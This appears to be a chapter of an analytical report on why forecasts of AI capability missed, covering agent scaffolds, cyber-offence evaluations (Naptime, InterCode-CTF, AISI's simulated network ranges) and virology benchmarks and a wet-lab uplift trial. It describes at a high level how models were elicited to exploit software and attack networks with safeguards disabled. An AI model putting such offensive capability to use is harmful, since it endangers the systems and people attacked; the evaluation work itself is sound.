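METR picks a scaffold for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks, so every time horizon partly reflects that choice. By late 2025 the choice of scaffold had come to matter less on SWE-bench Verified, but not on GAIA, the benchmark on which AutoGPT did so badly.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third had the model write a full plan, then carry it out from a fresh prompt. On the harder of these levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

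That 28-point gap is the largest in the study, but it should be discounted somewhat. It excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in Anthropic's software interface, and counting those as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool from the two planning scaffolds. Those two had identical tools, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% with one and 86% with the other. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A model that already plans at length before acting might gain less from a planning scaffold, so the effect could be smaller for agents as people normally run them.

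Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest. On the harder questions, the largest model had the widest gap, at 28 points, compared with 26 and 22 for the other two. The planning scaffolds made fewer than half as many tool calls as ReAct on these questions. They also recovered from errors more often, an ability AutoGPT had lacked, answering correctly in 51% to 57% of runs that hit a tool error, compared with 38% for ReAct.

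ReAct uses much the same kind of loop as AutoGPT. On GAIA's middle level, that kind of loop scored 0.4% with GPT-4 in 2023 and 56% with Opus 4.7 in 2026. The comparison is loose, since the tools differ and GAIA's practice answers have been public for years, but a better scaffold raised the Opus 4.7 score by at most half. The people who were excited about AutoGPT had the right design about two years before models could run it.

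## Early cybersecurity tests and forecasts that came out too low

By spring 2024, GPT-4 Turbo could fix real software bugs by working in a loop with the SWE-agent tool. Yet some researchers testing whether models could hack still asked for a single answer or allowed only a few steps. Most of them published no dated forecast, unlike the AI Digest survey, whose median for Cybench was too low. But companies and governments run these tests to decide what to prepare for, so people easily read "the model can't do this" as "models won't do this soon". Read that way, several results were far too low. In some cases the tests hadn't brought out everything the model could already do, and in others much better models arrived sooner than expected.

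### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

In April 2024, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta. They generated small programs with planted flaws and asked models for an input that would exploit each one. The programs were random so that no model could have memorised them, and every challenge had a solution. Complete success scored 1, and some challenges gave partial credit.

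On challenges about buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 and most models scored 0. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models weren't likely to disrupt cyberattack or defence "in their present states". They didn't present this as a permanent limit, because models that were better at coding also did better on these challenges.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, objected to how Meta had posed the problems. Meta's prompt contained the whole program and required one answer in a fixed format, with no written reasoning. The model could not test its guesses, although testing guesses is most of what a human researcher does.

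Their own system, Project Naptime, let a model browse the code, do exact calculations in Python and watch the program run in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the software checked automatically whether it had succeeded. (They hoped to take naps while it worked.) They ran the same models with Meta's prompt and with Naptime. These are the average scores on the buffer overflow challenges:

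| Model | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Google reported an improvement of up to 20 times by comparing the score of 0.05 in Meta's paper with a perfect score over many attempts. In a fairer comparison of single attempts, tools still raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71. More attempts without tools raised scores much less. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 over 20 attempts, all from half marks, so it half-solved about 40% of the challenges and fully solved none.

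GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. To use the tools, a model has to make several correct calls in a row, and smaller models often couldn't. The prompt also contributed to low scores because it left out the fact that the program had a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence with this information, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best-of-20 score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. A tester who hadn't tried changing the prompt would probably have attributed the lower score to the model.

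The gains were smaller on a second set of challenges, which covered more varied memory errors. GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when the researchers changed only the grading, adding a standard error detector so that crashes registered more consistently. Naptime raised the single-attempt score to just 0.36, though the best of 20 attempts reached 0.76.

Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of these challenges had an unintended easy solution. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score over 20 attempts was 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime on a single attempt (0.22 against 0.27) but much better on the best of 20 attempts (0.58 against 0.32). On these problems, the tools helped mainly when the model could start again after a bad attempt.

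The two researchers called what the models could do "rather basic" and thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter in security researchers' daily work. By November 2024, their team had used a successor called Big Sleep to find an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in time for its developers to fix it before release. One discovery doesn't amount to a change in daily work, and Big Sleep was looking for variants of known flaws, which gives a model a good place to start. Willison notes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that the system was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the models in the June table.

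Meta's literal conclusion has also held up, since nobody has shown that GPT-4 Turbo disrupted cyberattack or defence. But the scores were misleading, because readers could not tell from a 0.05 that the same model could solve every one of those challenges with a debugger and ten tries.

### The InterCode-CTF rerun

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises from a practice site for high-school students. In each exercise, the player must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in files or a system set up for the purpose. *InterCode* (2023) described solving these exercises as a process of trial and error, in which people and AI agents usually can't succeed in a single attempt.

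GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 exercises in 2023. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 it tried. That September, EnIGMA, a system with interactive tools designed for such exercises, solved 72 of 100. Then Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) that a simple agent had solved 81 of 85, or 95%.

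Those totals aren't strictly comparable. Palisade left out 15 exercises, mostly because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available. If all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among the remaining 85, its score would be 85%. DeepMind had also tested a different, older model, so the jump from 29% to 95% doesn't measure how badly anyone had tested Gemini.

Palisade's runs with GPT-4o give a cleaner measurement.

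| Set-up | Exercises solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o in the original loop, one attempt | 26 |
| GPT-4o in the original loop, ten attempts | 43 |
| GPT-4o in Palisade's loop, five attempts | 79 |
| The same, with o1-preview writing the plan | 81 |

The original loop allowed ten actions, showed the model only its last five, and cut each result to 500 characters. Palisade showed the full history and longer results, allowed 30 turns, and installed missing programs that the model had tried to use. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each action and made a plan partway through. Together with the repeated attempts, these changes let GPT-4o solve 53 more exercises with the same weights. Using a reasoning model for the plan added only two more exercises.

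Palisade also undid the changes one at a time. The model solved three fewer exercises without the plan and four fewer when limited to ten turns again. Going back to the old way of reading commands from the model's text did the most damage of any scaffold change, with eight fewer exercises solved. Some failures that had looked like an inability to hack were therefore formatting problems.

The original loop could make OpenAI's models appear to be getting worse at hacking. In a single attempt with it, the older GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 exercises, while GPT-4o solved 26.

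Memorisation may have inflated the scores, because an agent sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other exercises. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven took only a turn or two and may simply have been easy. Without those nine exercises, GPT-4o would still have solved at least 70 of the remaining 76 in Palisade's loop, and at most 26 in one attempt with the original. It had the same memorised flags, if any, in both cases, so memorisation can't explain much of the difference.

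### The AI Security Institute's trend

Naptime and Palisade held the model fixed and improved what surrounded it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures progress by running successive models in the same simple scaffold with the same token budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time horizon to self-contained hacking tasks, the longest of which takes an expert about 12 hours. AISI mostly reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

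In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is growth of almost 6 times a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

A rough calculation shows by how much. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. If its 16 minutes had doubled every eight months, the horizon in April would have been a little under half an hour, and at the faster rate about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. (Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking in September, in which case the real surprise was somewhat smaller.)

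AISI says its fitted curves aren't predictions, so it would be unfair to call the November estimate a failed forecast. But AISI tracks the trend to help governments prepare, and a government that had planned around the eight-month estimate would have had much less time than it thought.

The horizons are uncertain. Experts have timed only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on estimates for the rest. Six long tasks are also too few to show where the newest models start to fail. The faster trend seems more reliable, because the 4.7-month figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

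Since the scaffold and token limit stayed the same, better scaffolds and bigger budgets can't explain this growth. It came from newer models, though AISI can't tell how much was due to better pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning. AISI dates the 4.7-month trend from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, which suggests reasoning training played a large part. The fixed conditions also lower the scores. Without the token limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

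### Simulated networks

AISI also builds simulated company networks, because a real attacker has to get through many stages in a row and an exercise with one flaw tests only one skill. One of these networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent AISI used on it, an ordinary ReAct loop with standard security tools.

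Before April 2025, no model could solve even AISI's expert-level single exercises. A year later, Mythos Preview became the first to complete The Last Ones. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both test networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

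AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted weak path for models to find. The models received a goal and administrative control of the research part of the network, but no other guidance.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts the number of runs at 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Henry de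 Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." His staff had already seen models beat their trend that spring but still underestimated the next ones.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing machines first. The results therefore don't show how often the models would have beaten the network as designed. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, presumably had the same shortcut, so the mistake doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded.

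Shorter exercises had shown little of that difference. The security company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 100% for Astra and 94% for Sol on short network attack exercises, and 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. Failures compound over the many stages of a network attack, much as in LeCun's formula, so a small gain in reliability can turn constant failure into regular success.

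### How far the exercises resemble real attacks

Irregular found practically no progress on exercises in evading detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Zero Energy hardly tested this skill, because its machines had automatic protection but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intruder. An alert defender would have made the task harder. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and it disabled one Windows protection because that protection didn't work well in the simulation.

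Some of the other differences could have made Zero Energy either easier or harder to attack than a real company. It was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Most companies have all three, and some of them can help an attacker.

AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In September, Irregular had seen no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. The two organisations used different targets, so the difference in results could come from test difficulty as easily as from better elicitation.

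Sceptics have another reason not to treat these scores as a measure of harm. Epoch AI reports their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, but its release caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it can't show what the models would do without safeguards or if a skilled attacker used them. A forecaster who was badly wrong about the exercises since 2024 could still have been roughly right about the damage so far.

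## Biology: a benchmark forecast too low and a laboratory forecast too high

In biology, forecasters both underestimated and overestimated the same generation of models. One panel expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Another panel expected AI to more than double the share of beginners who could complete a set of laboratory tasks that summer, but the beginners with AI did no better than those without it.

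### The forecast of "after 2030"

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then asked for new estimates under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do by early 2026. One assumption was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory problems. The median expert initially put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% under that assumption.

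Respondents also forecast when models would reach each level. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped build the test, and found that o3 already had. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so some version of the model existed while many respondents were still answering. (AI Digest's respondents that winter also thought it unlikely that OpenAI's biological risk level would reach high in 2025, a question that Epoch AI later graded as a yes.)

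### What the test measures

The VCT has 322 questions, about two thirds of which include an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that 68 virologists contributed questions from their own work, and that the developers dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

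*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's format, in which each question lists 4 to 10 statements and a test-taker has to identify all the true ones. Random guessing would get at most about 6% of questions right. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though the questions were chosen to fit their specialities.

All-or-nothing marking magnifies differences in accuracy. Suppose a question has six statements and a test-taker judges each independently. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly gets all six right 23% of the time, and someone who judges 87% correctly does so 43% of the time. The virologists and o3 scored close to 23% and 43% respectively, so o3 may have been only moderately better at judging each statement.

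| Test-taker | VCT score | Percentile among the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own fields | 22.1% (average) | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th |
| GPT-5.5, version tested in April 2026 | 52.0% | 100th |

### How much did reasoning training contribute?

Reasoning training can't explain how AI first overtook individual virologists. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert, and *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that GPT-4o matched the median. Neither was a reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wasn't one, already scored 11.5 points above the experts' average, just over half of o3's lead over them.

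Much of the remaining 10-point gain may come from reasoning training, but Claude and o3 come from different companies, so their base models differ too. The gain was also small compared with the one in mathematics. On FrontierMath, the odds of solving a problem rose about 16-fold between the best earlier models and the version of o3 that OpenAI announced. The odds of getting a VCT question right rose only about 1.5-fold between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3.

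SecureBio's explanation gives most of the credit to pretraining. Several virologists agreed on the accepted answer to each question. A single virologist knows the methods he or she has used, whereas a model's training text includes papers, patents and forum posts from the whole field. If this explanation is right, the base model already contained much of the knowledge that the forecasters expected to be missing for another five years.

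However, the forecast concerned the best of five teams, a harder standard than the median individual. The institute reported that o3 met this standard but did not report that earlier models had. Reasoning training could therefore have enabled AI to outperform the best team, even though ordinary models had already outperformed most individuals.

Tools probably mattered less than they did in hacking or software. A test-taker has no program to run and no result to check, and the test's developers had removed questions that a simple search could answer. OpenAI's *deep research system card* describes a single-answer version of SecureBio's virology questions, on which an early o3 with web browsing scored 62%, 21 points more than GPT-4o. OpenAI says browsing still improved the score because the model found useful information, though not the answers themselves. It doesn't say how much of the 21-point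 difference came from browsing, and some may have come from the model's reasoning training.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* gives a cleaner comparison on a different test, which covers practical knowledge that people rarely write down. Browsing added 7% for o3 and nothing for o4-mini. On a third test, which asks for written corrections to faulty laboratory procedures, every version of both models scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists, except a version of o3 with browsing and no refusal training. The experts' forecast would have looked much less mistaken if the institute had asked about that third test.

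Experts may also have known little about what models could already do. After the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model that matched them on such problems would help in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains in productivity, but none used language models in their work. These virologists weren't the institute's respondents, but if the two groups had similar habits, many of the forecasts started from an outdated view of the technology.

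### What the 1.5% estimate means

The respondents were imagining a world with models as good at virology as o3, and most thought such models were at least five years away. Learning that one already existed might have made them more worried, or it might have persuaded them that a high score was easier to reach than they had thought and therefore meant less. o3's score therefore does not show that the risk of an epidemic rose fivefold.

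There is some reason to doubt that they had a firm idea of what the score would mean. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% on the assumption that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% for matching a team on a written test, though making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering questions is. Medians from separate questions are noisy, and a model that good at troubleshooting might also help trained scientists. Still, the influenza assumption should probably have produced a much higher number than the test did. (It fell to 0.4% when experts also assumed that companies protected their models against misuse and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.)

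*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, published in AI Frontiers, drew a stronger conclusion from the scores, arguing that public models with these skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". OpenAI was more cautious, judging in April 2025 that o3 was below its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, but it expected models to reach that level soon.

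### Beginners in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site tested what beginners could do with these models in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

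The participants then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory and five tasks that modelled parts of making a virus, but no written procedures. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added after about six weeks. The companies' safety filters were off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

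Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, or 5.2%, compared with five of the 76 without it, or 6.6%.

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a second panel to predict these numbers. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median forecasts.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
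|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Bad luck could explain the error for the internet group but not for the AI group. If each of the 76 internet participants had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer would succeed about 9% of the time. If each of the 77 AI participants had a 27% chance, the probability of four or fewer successes would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about 0.4%.

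The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mostly because they overestimated beginners' skill. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the panel as a whole expected it to more than double. People who have done this work for years may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. Superforecasters came closest, although they had done worse than experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Their forecasts were lower than the experts' both times, which made them less accurate on benchmarks but more accurate here. With only 17 virologists, though, the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

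### What the trial can't rule out

A trial with nine successes can't detect a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimated only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers did find signs of a smaller effect. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. Combining all five tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The range is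 consistent with a useful benefit but probably not with a very large one.

The trial's tasks were easier than a real attempt because they left out work such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and a determined person could take longer or find a trained partner. The participants also used ordinary chat products, without a scaffold designed for laboratory work. The researchers warn against treating their result as the most harm that models of that time could enable.

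### The same models at a computer

The study by Zhang and colleagues used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, but the beginners worked only at a computer. It gave them eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and compared those who could use AI with those who had only the internet.

On the VCT, beginners scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, the latter about what guessing might produce. The beginners with AI also outscored the expert virologists, who got 22.2%. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

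The evidence has weaknesses, but the gains on seven of the eight test sets were too large and consistent for them to explain. Only ten people did all the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and everyone knew which condition they were in. AI brought no gain on the eighth set, a long virology task, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model that could find or recall it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

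Models often scored higher alone than beginners did with AI. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while beginners with AI scored 25%. On the VCT, o3 alone scored 43.8%, while beginners who could consult it scored 27.7%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers but lacked the knowledge to tell which were right. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where beginners with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. That result is less reliable because a few participants had found some of the exam's questions online.

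### Why a good score gave so little help

A benchmark question contains a good description of the problem, usually written by an expert. In the laboratory, a beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. A model can be excellent at the part the VCT tests and still be little help with these steps. Anyone who forecast the trial's result from the models' scores assumed that beginners could do them all.

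The participants' experience fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The models often gave wrong technical specifications on the task that depended most on exact ones. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think AI helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

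Poor use of the models may also have contributed. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are visual. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about as many as o3 used on four ARC-AGI puzzles at its cheaper setting. But people who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task, so encouraging more use might not have changed the result. Hong and colleagues suspect that participants needed more prompting skill than four hours of training could give them.

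Some developers now make the same distinction when they report scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

### How the panel changed its mind

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the second panel the trial's results and asked again about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 people who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

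The panel also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Its median estimate of the risk then rose to 0.7%, less than half the first panel's 1.5% estimate for a score on a written test. The two panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, but it is still strange that success in a laboratory seemed less alarming than success on a written test.

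The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. That is surprisingly close agreement after a single trial, especially as the models kept improving. By April 2026, according to SecureBio, a test version of GPT-5.5 had outscored every virologist who had taken the VCT.

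## What the forecasts had in common and what explains the errors

Of the ten predictions and test scores below, eight were too low and two were too high. They aren't a random sample, so the count is weak evidence of how often forecasters are wrong. LeCun's claims about planning and the hopes for AutoGPT are left out because nobody put numbers on them.

| Case | Forecast or score | Outcome | Error | What closed the gap | Same base model? |
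|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low | Further training on mathematical text, then voting | Only for the voting |
| ARC-AGI, by June 2025 | 80% unlikely | 87.5% in December 2024, at high compute | Too low | Reasoning training and test-time compute | No |
| AI gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% to 8.6% likely | Yes, in July 2025 | Too low | Reasoning training and parallel attempts | Not disclosed |
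| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Too low | Newer models and a corrected benchmark | No |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold, start of 2026 | 54% | About 74% | Too low | Models trained to work as agents | No |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents, start of 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Too high | – | No |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low | Newer models | No |
| Buffer overflow challenges, GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | 0.05 | 0.71 in one attempt, 1.00 in twenty | Too low | Tools, then repeated attempts | Yes |
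| AI matches the best team on the virology test | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Too low | Mostly pretraining, perhaps reasoning training | No |
| Beginners finishing laboratory tasks with AI, 2025 | 27% | 5.2% | Too high | – | – |

Only the buffer overflow challenges used the same model weights throughout, and they were a test rather than a forecast. In most other cases, newer models arrived along with better tools and more test-time compute, and companies seldom disclosed how much each contributed. The errors alone therefore can't show that forecasters underrated tools and test-time compute, and the reasons the forecasters gave are better evidence.

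### Three premises

The ceiling assumption combines three beliefs:

1. A model's ability follows the amount of compute used to train it.
2. Whatever developers add after pretraining gives a small, constant gain.
3. A score obtained with today's methods is close to the most the model can do.

Someone who holds all three can forecast a benchmark with one line:

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(training compute) + *d*

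*d* is the number of points that prompts, tools, further training and extra attempts add to a model's score. If *d* stays constant, a line fitted to past scores already includes it, and the forecaster only has to predict training compute. If *d* rises from 5 points to 30, the forecast will be 25 points too low even with a perfect compute estimate. Mistaking a model's current score for its limit is a separate error, because it misjudges a model that already exists.

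None of these forecasters stated all three beliefs. In the 2021 MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues drew a trend line based only on model size, which comes close to stating that ability follows compute. But they also wrote that large gains would need new algorithms, so they didn't expect all additions to stay small. Hypermind's participants left almost no reasoning, so their beliefs can only be inferred from their forecasts. They were nearly certain that no model would pass 20%, which suggests that they took existing scores as roughly what models could do.

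The critics of 2023 and 2024 mostly denied that ability follows compute. LeCun thought that only a redesign, not more size and data, would fix reasoning, which is an extreme version of the belief that additions give small gains. Kambhampati and Chollet didn't share that belief, since both recommended adding search or a verifier. Chollet was wrong about how soon somebody would make this work.

The 2022 tournament left a fuller record because each team had to write down its arguments, which Hadshar collects in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* One team cited experts who thought deep learning had limits that neither more compute nor "relatively easy algorithmic improvements" could remove. Another warned that extending a trend line hides the point at which a method stops improving. A third conceded that most of its members might "drastically underestimate the near-future advances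 of AI". These arguments were about general human-level AI and the catastrophes it might cause, so applying them to the same people's forecasts for MATH or the olympiad takes some guesswork. They do suggest that some participants were more pessimistic than the ceiling assumption requires. Someone who believes that ability follows compute still expects larger models to keep improving, which these teams doubted.

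In software, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, so they did not treat a single score as a model's limit. But their method kept the gap between the two nearly constant, at 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 points in the forecast for 2026. AI Digest's respondents gave much higher FrontierMath forecasts after o3, so the early ones had presumably expected reasoning training to add little, though few of them explained their answers.

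Meta's hacking test allowed the model one answer and no tools, so its score is a good guide to ability only if the model couldn't do much better with tools or more attempts. Bhatt and colleagues never claimed that it couldn't, though readers could easily mistake the score for the limit of the model's ability. AISI deliberately keeps its scaffold and token budget fixed and warns that its curves aren't predictions, so none of the three beliefs applies to it.

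None of the three explanations is documented for the virology forecast either. A simpler explanation is that many of the experts hadn't used the models. The panel that predicted the laboratory trial's results made a different mistake by assuming that beginners could use most of a model's knowledge.

### Forecasts of training compute

The tournament's superforecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend on training. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 as $35 million. Epoch AI already put the figure at $60 million in 2023. Their forecasts of growth were further off. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that they expected spending to rise by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range is 34% to 91%.

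Most of the low forecasts started from current costs and applied what one team called a "modest multiplier". Some participants thought training costs had settled at around $10 million. One team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla because suitable text was running short.

Three of the superforecasters' medians can be combined. They imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years, and that the compute needed for a given result would halve every 1.6 years. The rates add up:

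1/8.4 + 1/4.1 + 1/1.6 ≈ 1 doubling a year

Effective training compute, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, would then grow about 16-fold in four years. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated the historical trend at roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*. The comparison is loose, since the 1.6-year figure is for image recognition and the spending and price figures are averages up to 2050. But a forecaster who used inputs like these and believed only that ability follows compute would still have greatly underestimated progress.

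This explanation works better for distant dates than for near ones. The superforecasters' estimate for 2024 was too low by a factor of about two or somewhat more. Minerva gained about 11 points on MATH for each tenfold increase in size, so doubling a model's size would have added only about 3. Forecasters also could not have predicted DeepSeek-R1's 62-point gain on a school mathematics competition from a better forecast of pretraining budgets, because that gain came without a new base model.

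### Effort and general pessimism

Low effort may explain part of Hypermind's error, since its participants could expect to earn only about $20 per question. It explains the errors in the four-month tournament of 2022 less well, where participants could win prizes for good written arguments. According to *Language models surprised us*, machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people were surprised by language models in 2022 and 2023, and these groups can't all have been careless in the same way.

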